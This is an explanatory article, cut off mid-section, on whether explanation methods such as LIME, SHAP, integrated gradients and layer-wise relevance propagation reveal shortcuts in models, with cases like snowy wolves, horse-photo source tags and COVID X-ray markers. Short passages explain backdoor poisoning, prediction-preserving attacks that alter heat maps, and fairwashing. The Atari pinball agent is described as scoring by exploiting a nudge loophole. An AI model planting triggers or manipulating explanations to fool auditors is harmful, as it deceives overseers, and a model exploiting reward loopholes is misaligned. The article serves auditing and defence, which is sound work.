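# Can explanations of learned models reveal spurious correlations and security weaknesses, and can the explanations be manipulated?

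## What do explanation methods compute, and which weaknesses might they reveal?

Machine-learning models learn their own rules from examples. A neural network's rules are spread over millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the model labelled one chest scan "pneumonia" and another "healthy". An explanation method takes a trained model, usually with one input, and returns an account of what drives the output, such as a heat map over the scan, a list of weighted words, or a handful of training examples. Most of these methods are post hoc, meaning that they run after training, on a model not designed to be readable. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists regulatory audit, model debugging and scientific discovery among their uses. People who audit or debug a model hope that a flaw in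 it will be visible in the explanation.

### Shortcuts, backdoors and adversarial examples

A feature is any part of the input that a model can use, such as a pixel, a word, a column in a table, or something higher-level like the colour of a bird's wing. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. More precisely, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from a group at TU Darmstadt, defines a feature as relevant if people want the model to use it to solve the task, and a correlation as spurious if it is between the label and any other feature, however strong the correlation is.

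The survey's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label. That correlation exists in the world, but others come from how the data was collected, such as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and no others. Both are spurious if the aim is to recognise the bird. If the aim were to recognise the habitat, the background would be relevant and the plumage would be spurious. Nothing in the data or the model marks a feature as spurious, so a person has to decide, and an explanation can at most show them the feature.

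Statisticians use "spurious" differently, to mean that a correlation is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, but the link is stable and could be useful.

A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ from it systematically. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When they moved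 the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. Tests on pictures with the old layout could not have revealed this, because classifying by position and classifying by shape give the same answers on those pictures.

The same paper describes a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff place on the scan. Because the share of patients with pneumonia differs between hospitals, it could make a reasonable guess from the hospital alone. Ordinary training doesn't discourage this, because it rewards low error regardless of how the model achieves it. *Navigating Shortcuts* collects evidence that models tend to rely on whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy, which is often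 the spurious one.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Baniecki and Biecek describe the usual setting, in which the attacker has access to the model, perhaps because its owner outsourced the training, and poisons the training data. For example, the attacker might add a small sticker to some images and mislabel them. The trained model then misclassifies images with the sticker but otherwise behaves like a clean model.

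An adversarial example is an input that an attacker crafts against a trained model, without needing to alter the training data or the weights. Baniecki and Biecek write this as a small change $x \to x'$ that yields $f(x) \neq f(x')$, where $f$ is the model. The change may be invisible noise over a whole image, a printed patch, a single pixel, or a misspelling in a text.

A shortcut arises by accident during training, a backdoor is planted deliberately during training, and an adversarial example is made afterwards. These categories overlap. *Navigating Shortcuts* counts data poisoning as a way of inducing spurious correlations on purpose, and inside the model a trigger and a metal token are much alike, since each is a feature that changes the output and should not. Shortcuts can also be attacked, because anyone who knew about the token could put one on a scan. The three differ in how often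 the feature appears, which matters a good deal for explanations. The cue behind a shortcut is common in ordinary data, while a trigger appears only in inputs the attacker has prepared, and an adversarial perturbation does not exist until someone computes it.

### From the gradient to Shapley values

Most of the work on explanations concerns feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its part in the output. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for one class and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ for the features of the input. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

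$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes by a very small amount. For a neural network it takes a single backward pass, the same computation that training uses. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value, $\phi_i = x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$. In a linear model this is simply coefficient times value, and, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, note, it then equals the exact contribution of each feature.

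Because neural networks are not linear, the gradient can miss a feature that the score depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input that computes $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The score rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit, even though the whole score comes from it.

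Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the rest, so the formula gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full score. In general, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its class to meet certain formal requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that others have since found counterexamples to the original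 claims. They give new proofs of uniqueness under four different sets of requirements.

The baseline is the reference input against which the method measures each feature's contribution. It represents the absence of the features, and for images Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how the choice of baseline can change the attributions, using the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature receives ½. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature receives 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Neither attribution is wrong, because each explains the same prediction relative to a different baseline.

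LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients and can treat the model as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from parts of the input that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. The program switches off random subsets of these parts, deleting the words or greying out the patches, and records the model's score for each damaged copy. Then it fits a simple model $g$ to those scores, usually a linear one with few terms:

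$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is a damaged copy, $z'$ is the list of zeros and ones that records which parts survived in it, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated fits. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. The paper's implementation first selects the $K$ most useful parts, then sets their weights with a least-squares fit. The explanation can only be expressed in terms of the parts defined at the start. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches will reveal the role of the tone, because it is in all of them.

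SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

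$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to the features already known, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before it in a random order. Feature $i$'s score is therefore the average change in the prediction when its value is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Sarpong and Commey write that the exact sum is infeasible to compute with more than about twenty features, so programs estimate it from samples. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights.

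Integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation can give different attributions even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it sets the minimum along the whole path, while the Shapley calculation gives each feature ½. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

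A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires substitute values for the features outside $S$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, the model's average output over inputs that share the known values. In practice, they mostly assume that the features are independent and take the missing values from other inputs. This produces artificial combinations, such as one patient's age with another's test results, much as LIME produces photographs with parts greyed out. The explanation therefore depends on how the model responds to off-distribution inputs, which are unlike those it receives in use. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated in 2017 that this could distort attributions.

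### One model, several explanations

A made-up version of the pneumonia case is small enough to work by hand. A model scores an X-ray as

$$f = 0.2 \times \text{lesion} + 0.8 \times \text{hospital tag},$$

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Four fifths of the weight sits on the tag, so this is about as plain a shortcut as one could write down. Suppose that half of the patients have a lesion, that half of the scans carry a tag, and that the two are independent. Both features then average 0.5, and so does the model's output. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score is the coefficient times the distance from the average, $w_i (x_i - E[x_i])$. For a patient with a lesion, the methods give these scores:

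| Method | Tag present: lesion, tag | Tag absent: lesion, tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Gradient × input | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, −0.4 |
| SHAP, averages 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, −0.4 |

On a scan with the tag, every row shows the problem. On a scan without it, gradient × input gives the lesion 0.2 and the tag 0, so a radiologist would think the model uses only the lesion. Both numbers are correct, and the tag gets 0 because it was absent and added nothing to this score. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, also misses the problem on such a scan, because it only switches off parts that are present and never tries the scan with a tag added.

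SHAP does give the missing tag a nonzero score, −0.4, because its absence lowers the model's output by 0.4 compared with the average scan. The average output of 0.5, plus 0.1, minus 0.4, equals the model's actual output of 0.2. (Lundberg and Lee give the constant term in this formula as the model's intercept, which is 0 here, but the scores only add up if it is the average output.) Integrated gradients gives the same numbers when its baseline is moved from 0 to 0.5, so the tag's nonzero score comes from the choice of reference point rather than anything special about Shapley values.

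Whether SHAP reveals the tag on a scan without it also depends on how common the tag is. If only 2% of scans carried one, its score on such a scan would be $0.8 \times (0 - 0.02) = -0.016$, small enough to miss beside the lesion's score. A backdoor trigger never appears in clean data, so its average there is 0 and its score on any clean input is exactly 0. The plain gradient in the table is 0.8 whether or not the tag is present, but that is because the model is linear. In a network whose score had levelled off, the gradient for the same tag could be near zero.

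Correlation between the features makes a shortcut harder to detect. Suppose the tag and the lesion now always occur together, again in half of the patients. If SHAP treats them as independent, a patient with both still gets scores of 0.1 and 0.4, even though the calculation relies on scans with a lesion and no tag, which do not exist in this population. If SHAP conditions on the known values, as its definition prescribes, either feature determines the other, and the scores become 0.25 and 0.25. A model that used only the tag, or only the lesion, would get the same scores. Such an explanation describes how informative the features are about the output, and it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

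Specialists disagree about which version to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking the correlation for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, object that this tests the model on points that never occur in the data. Breaking the correlation seems better for finding shortcuts, even though it uses off-distribution inputs.

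### Beyond scores for single features

Grad-CAM makes heat maps for image networks with convolutional layers, which scan a picture with small filters and record where each filter responds. It takes the response maps from one of these layers, normally the last, and weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. It then adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting heat map is coarse and has to be stretched to the size of the image, so a small tag in the corner may appear as a blob.

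Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network. At each layer, it splits the score among the units below in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. Sarpong and Commey note that under one common splitting rule, in a network of rectified linear units without bias terms, the method is equivalent to gradient × input.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that people can name. In Baniecki and Biecek's example, the prediction is "zebra" and the concept is stripes. The user collects images of stripes and random images, then fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups by the activations they produce in one layer of the network. The gradient of the "zebra" score along the direction that the classifier finds indicates this sensitivity.

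Influence functions trace a prediction to training examples. They estimate, without retraining the model, how much its error on a given input would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. For the X-ray model, we would hope to find other scans with a tag among the most influential examples.

Feature visualisation creates an artificial image that makes a chosen unit inside the network, or an output class, respond as strongly as possible. The method needs no particular input, because a program builds the image by adjusting its pixels step by step. People then look at the image and try to say what the unit detects.

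These methods differ in what the user must know beforehand. To get a TCAV score for the hospital tag, the user must first think of tags and collect pictures of them, whereas a heat map or an influential training scan can in principle show a cue that no one had suspected.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model depends on, and plausible if it looks sensible to people. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input being explained, since only a complete description of the model could match it everywhere. People easily confuse faithfulness with plausibility, partly because plausibility is much easier to check. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a common test for image explanations, which measures how well a heat map overlaps with a box that a person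 has drawn around the object. A heat map can score perfectly on this test and still be unfaithful if the model relied on something outside the box.

For the pneumonia model, a faithful heat map highlights the metal token, which a doctor would find absurd, while a plausible one highlights the lung. People looking for weaknesses therefore need explanations that are faithful but implausible, and they will discard these if they trust only what looks medically reasonable.

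An explanation used to check a model may not show the model's weakness. The hospital tag calculation suggests that whether it does depends on the method, the input and the baseline, even when nobody has manipulated anything.

The other question is whether someone can manipulate the explanation. A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation but not the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so slightly that people could hardly see the change and the network's output stayed nearly constant, yet the heat map became one they had chosen in advance. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction while the explanation still looks normal, as someone planting a backdoor would want. The manipulator may also be the model's owner, as in fairwashing, which uses explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair.

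Some manipulation requires no technical attack. A vendor selling the X-ray model could show a hospital explanations from gradient × input only for scans that have no tag. All of the numbers would be correct, but the model would appear to rely only on lesions.

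## Have explanations uncovered shortcuts in real models?

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans had learned to read the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he did not see the face. Hiding the face was an intervention test, in which someone adds, removes or changes a suspected cue and checks whether the answer changes. Several research teams have used such tests to expose shortcuts in learned models, usually after an explanation suggested what to change.

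### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately created the best-known example of a shortcut. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from one of Google's image networks. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

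They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and what they thought it was using. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

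That is a large change in a small group. But the study had no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and nearly half of the students had already thought of snow before seeing any explanation. More importantly, the researchers already knew which shortcut the model used.

Another of their experiments used flaws that nobody had planted. The 20 Newsgroups collection includes online posts about Christianity and atheism, and the message headers and authors' names often reveal the topic. The team trained one classifier on the original posts and a second on a version with many of these clues removed. On held-out posts from the collection, the first classifier scored 94.0% and the second 88.6%. On web pages about the two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the worse model. Online workers with no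 expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations for at most six posts.

It mattered which posts they saw. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program to choose them. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute weight of word $j$ in the explanation of post $i$. The program gives each word an importance $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$ and looks for the set $V$ of posts that maximises

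$$c(V) = \sum_{j\,:\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V} I_j ,$$

the total importance of all words that appear in at least one chosen explanation. It builds the set greedily, each time adding the post that raises the total most. The workers did much better with these posts than with random ones. The scheme doesn't carry over directly to photographs, because the same word recurs in many posts while a patch of pixels belongs to a single picture. Ribeiro and colleagues left images to later work.

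### A source tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a shortcut in unaltered photographs. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures, they compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both recognised horses with excellent test accuracy.

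Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but the lower left corner of the picture for the Fisher vector model. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag in that corner naming the source of the photograph. The researchers write that the tags had gone unnoticed until then.

They then tested the claim without the heat map, by editing pictures in two ways. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's, so damage to the picture can't explain the drop. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

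The same team also studied a network that had learned to play Atari Pinball better than people do. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers watched its games and saw that it scored endlessly by nudging the virtual table, which the game allowed but a real machine would not. This is more a loophole in the game than a spurious feature, but the score alone would not have revealed the strategy either.

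Finding the tag took some luck, because a heat map can highlight it only in a picture that has one, and four fifths of the horse pictures have none. Someone who opened the heat maps for five random horse pictures would have a $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ chance of getting no tagged picture.

### Clustering the heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which goes through a whole class of pictures at once:

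1. The program computes a heat map for every picture of the class.
2. It shrinks all the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the later steps and makes the maps comparable.
3. It groups similar maps by spectral clustering. This method treats the maps as a network, with strong links between maps that resemble each other, and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them.
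4. It uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from those links to judge how many groups there are. If the maps fell into $k$ completely separate groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues would be zero, so a few small values followed by a jump suggest a few distinct groups. A person then opens each group and looks at the pictures.

The calculation does not mark any group as wrong, so a person has to recognise that a corner of the picture is an odd place to look for evidence of a horse.

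SpRAy found four ways that the Fisher vector classifier recognised a horse: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by a tag on upright pictures, and by a tag on wide ones. The tag probably forms two groups because it lands in a different place when the program squeezes pictures of different shapes into the same grid. A cue that moved around freely would presumably be harder to find this way.

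The more impressive result was that SpRAy revealed a flaw in the neural network, which had looked like the sound one of the two models. SpRAy showed a distinct group of aeroplane heat maps with the relevance at the borders of the picture. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network had learned to use it. When the researchers changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly. They had already inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this.

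Models trained without class labels can also rely on shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts* gives an example from anomaly detection, where a model learns what normal data look like and flags anything that differs.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) were suspicious of the training data because the positive images came from one source and the negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

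They rebuilt a model of this kind, using positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and negative images from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. The model did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models showed the same gap, and so did a test that counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

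DeGrave and colleagues then used an explanation method called expected gradients to find out what the model had learned. It is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case the negative training images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows left over from journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

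The researchers also trained generative adversarial networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and vice versa. These networks changed the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the borders. Because the networks learn from the images alone, their changes show which cues are present in the data. To test whether the classifier responded to these changes, the researchers ran it on the altered images, and it reliably switched its prediction.

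Then they edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the model's log odds for COVID-19. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and the positive image's fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their $p$-values imply that four of these raised the negative image's log odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, added 6.57. These figures come from single worked examples, so they are better evidence that the model can respond to a marker than of how much markers matter on average.

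Here the suspicion and the failed test in Spain came before the explanations, which identified the cues. The explanations were still useful, because a test at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that, even at new hospitals, networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. A model that relies on such cues keeps part of its accuracy there without using signs of the disease. The researchers inferred, but did not measure directly, that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

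Janizek and DeGrave discuss these models in a 2021 news article from the Allen School, their computer science department at the University of Washington. Janizek says that such a model can appear to work well on a few X-rays, and that the problems only become clear over many. DeGrave says that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent, although at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals for unknown purposes.

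Some cues in COVID-19 data affect the whole image, so a heat map cannot locate them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each test for one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, the data contain that shortcut. COVIDx, an open data set compiled by computer scientists, contained both shortcuts, while three data sets curated by medical professionals contained neither. The method does not show whether a particular diagnostic model uses a shortcut, but unlike LIME, it can find one that covers the whole image.

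### Automating the search

More recently, researchers have tried to reduce how much people have to inspect by hand. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from a classifier's training texts. A language model reads batches of them without the labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps patterns that are statistically associated with a label and remain so on a second portion of the data.

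An association in the data doesn't show that the classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava give the example of the word "never" in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears. To find out whether a classifier relies on a pattern, they first look at texts where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and check whether the classifier predicts that label too often. If it does, a language model rewrites such texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, code confirms the removal, and another language model checks the meaning. The test statistic is the average of

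$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}}),$$

where $y$ is the label that goes with the pattern. A clearly negative average counts as evidence that the classifier relies on the pattern.

BERT, a widely used language model, relied on nine of ten candidate patterns in MNLI, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on six. The pipeline confirmed no shortcuts on two collections of film reviews, where the task is to tell praise from criticism. When a text contains several patterns, the edit removes them together by default, so part of a harmful pattern's effect could be attributed to a harmless one that often accompanies it. On a second data set, of toxic online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removes one pattern and keeps the others.

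In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) start from feature attributions. They mask 100-millisecond segments of a sound clip and fit a second model that predicts the classifier's output from which segments are masked, much as LIME does. Six audio-language models then describe the most important tenth of the clip. A language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts per class, and the researchers keep a concept if at least three of the six audio-language models support it.

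The researchers built shortcuts into the training data so that they would know which ones were there. In one training set every applause clip also contained laughter, and in a matching set none did. They did the same for dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. They counted a classifier as having learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse when the companion sound was missing. Four of the five classifiers did. For liquids, average recall fell from 0.847 to 0.579.

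The pipeline named three of the four learned shortcuts and described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound". Its output for the dog classifier correctly omitted clocks, which that classifier had not learned to use. Bolaños and colleagues point out that the companion sounds never appear in the concepts for the clean classifiers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they had excluded those sounds from the clips used for those classifiers. The dog classifier is the only real test for false alarms, and one test isn't enough to estimate how often they occur.

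Averaging a set of heat maps can hide a cue that appears in different places in different pictures. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compare each picture's maps from three models: the one under audit, a reference model trained on roughly balanced data, and a model that predicts the suspected attribute, such as the background in the waterbird photographs. They divide each map into a grid, rank the cells, and measure how closely the audited model's ranking matches the attribute model's after subtracting what the reference model explains. Finally, they group pictures whose maps show similar patterns.

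Tests on five data sets, including faces, chest X-rays and skin lesions, showed that several patterns with different error rates can coexist in one data set. An auditor can use the groups to find pictures on which the model is likely to fail. Someone has to name the suspected attribute first, so the method will not find attributes that nobody suspected.

Work on encrypted network traffic has moved away from explanations. The task is to identify which application or malware produced a stream of data without reading its contents. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, cite earlier findings that some models identified mobile apps by the timestamps in packet headers, a shortcut that can fail on other networks. They object that methods of inspecting a classifier depend too much on the classifier and tool used. Their program, BiasSeeker, which they ran on 19 public data sets,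 measures how much information each header field carries about the label. People then use expert knowledge to sort the highest-ranking fields.

Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that a field a model uses as a shortcut must carry some information about the label, and should therefore rank high. But the field may carry only a little information, and two fields that are useless alone can determine the label together. A high rank also doesn't prove that a model uses the field. RoBERTa, for example, was unaffected by four of the ten text patterns.

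### Repairing a model after the discovery

Deleting words can repair a text classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to mark words in the explanations that should not affect the classification, retrained the newsgroup classifier without them, and repeated this twice with new workers. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds, the classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

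Nobody can delete "snow" from an image classifier's vocabulary, so repairs for images are more involved. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, reimplemented and compared five of them:

- Projective ClArC, from Anders and colleagues (2022), finds the direction inside the network that corresponds to the artefact, using the same concept vectors as TCAV, and removes it. For a unit vector $v$ in that direction, the simplest version replaces the activations $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$.
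- Right Reason ClArC uses the same kind of direction but retrains the model with a penalty for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation generates slightly altered pictures that would flip the prediction, and adds them to the training data so that the artefact stops predicting the label.
- Group DRO trains the model to do well on whichever group of pictures it handles worst.
- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which all groups are equally common.

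The groups here are combinations of class and artefact, such as horses with and without a tag. Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard by using little data in which the artefact almost always appeared with the label, including in the images they used to choose settings. They argue that earlier tests often made repair look easier than it is by using data with many exceptions to this pattern.

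The methods based on explanations generally beat the other two, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved the models most consistently. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced this method, so a replication by another group would be useful.

All of the repair methods Delzer and Bender tested, except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, need labels showing which pictures contain the artefact. Labelling the pictures by hand is often infeasible. They tried SpRAy as a substitute, but it worked poorly when the feature was complex or the exceptions were rare. Having so few exceptions also made it hard to tell which settings of a repair method worked best. An auditor who has correctly identified a shortcut may therefore still lack the labels needed to remove it, or the data to confirm that it is gone.

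Ravuru and Srivastava avoid the labelling problem for text because their patterns are code, which can sort the training examples into groups automatically. With these groups, Deep Feature Reweighting reached 70.1% accuracy on the worst-performing group in the toxic-comment data, as good as with human labels. Correcting for the candidate patterns did not help on the film reviews, where the intervention test had found no shortcut.

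### Published successes and unpublished misses

These cases show that explanations can reveal shortcuts in real models, but not how often they do. A team that finds a source tag on horse pictures has a result to publish. A team that sees nothing strange in its heat maps usually doesn't, even if the model has a shortcut that the maps failed to show. Estimating a detection rate takes experiments in which someone knows every shortcut in advance and counts how many the explanations miss.

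The list is also shorter if it includes only shortcuts that nobody suspected. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the snow deliberately and already knew about the newsgroup headers. DeGrave and colleagues had reason to distrust their data before computing any maps. Bolaños and colleagues introduced the laughter deliberately, and other researchers had already documented the MNLI biases that Ravuru and Srivastava highlight. The clearest surprises are the source tag and the aeroplane padding, which both come from the same team and the same benchmark. The padding is evidence both for and against explanations, since people looking at the heat maps missed it before the clustering found it.

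Readers of explanations can also make the opposite error and see a shortcut where there is none. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports that the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area outlined by radiologists for 57.5% of findings with one chest X-ray model and 38.1% with another. Radiologists who marked the most representative point themselves landed inside the area 88.8% of the time. A bright spot in the wrong place is therefore common, and the map alone can't show whether the model relies on something irrelevant or the map is just coarse or unfaithful.

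An intervention test can show that a model relies on a shortcut, so the horse and COVID-19 cases are the strongest of the set. Such a test needs a control, because pasting in a tag or transplanting a shoulder also makes the image unlike the training data, and the model may respond to the clumsy editing. DeGrave and colleagues used a thousand random patches as a control. The Ferrari test had none, but it would be odd if clumsy editing alone had made the model classify a car as a horse.

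## How often do explanations reveal a shortcut the user does not know about?

Researchers measure how often explanations miss shortcuts by planting one that the reader of the explanation does not know about. They add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm that the model relies on the mark, and check whether the explanations show it.

### Confirming that the model uses the planted feature

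A model can ignore a planted feature, even one that predicts the label perfectly. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on synthetic images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the label. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An evaluator who assumed that the network used both would have given a correct heat map a lower score for leaving out the centre.

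An early large test had a related problem. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on pictures that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate at telling sky from bamboo in pictures without animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They compared heat maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that placed all the relevance on the background. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that a network trained on these pictures can also be accurate on the animals alone. A faithful map might then highlight both the animal and the background, in which case the ideal map would be wrong.

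The scores are also hard to interpret. The 2020 study used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images and equals 1 if they are identical. Against the ideal map, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient target, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and one of the two worst rose from 0.075 to 0.98. The lenient target was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, so each method was partly compared with itself.

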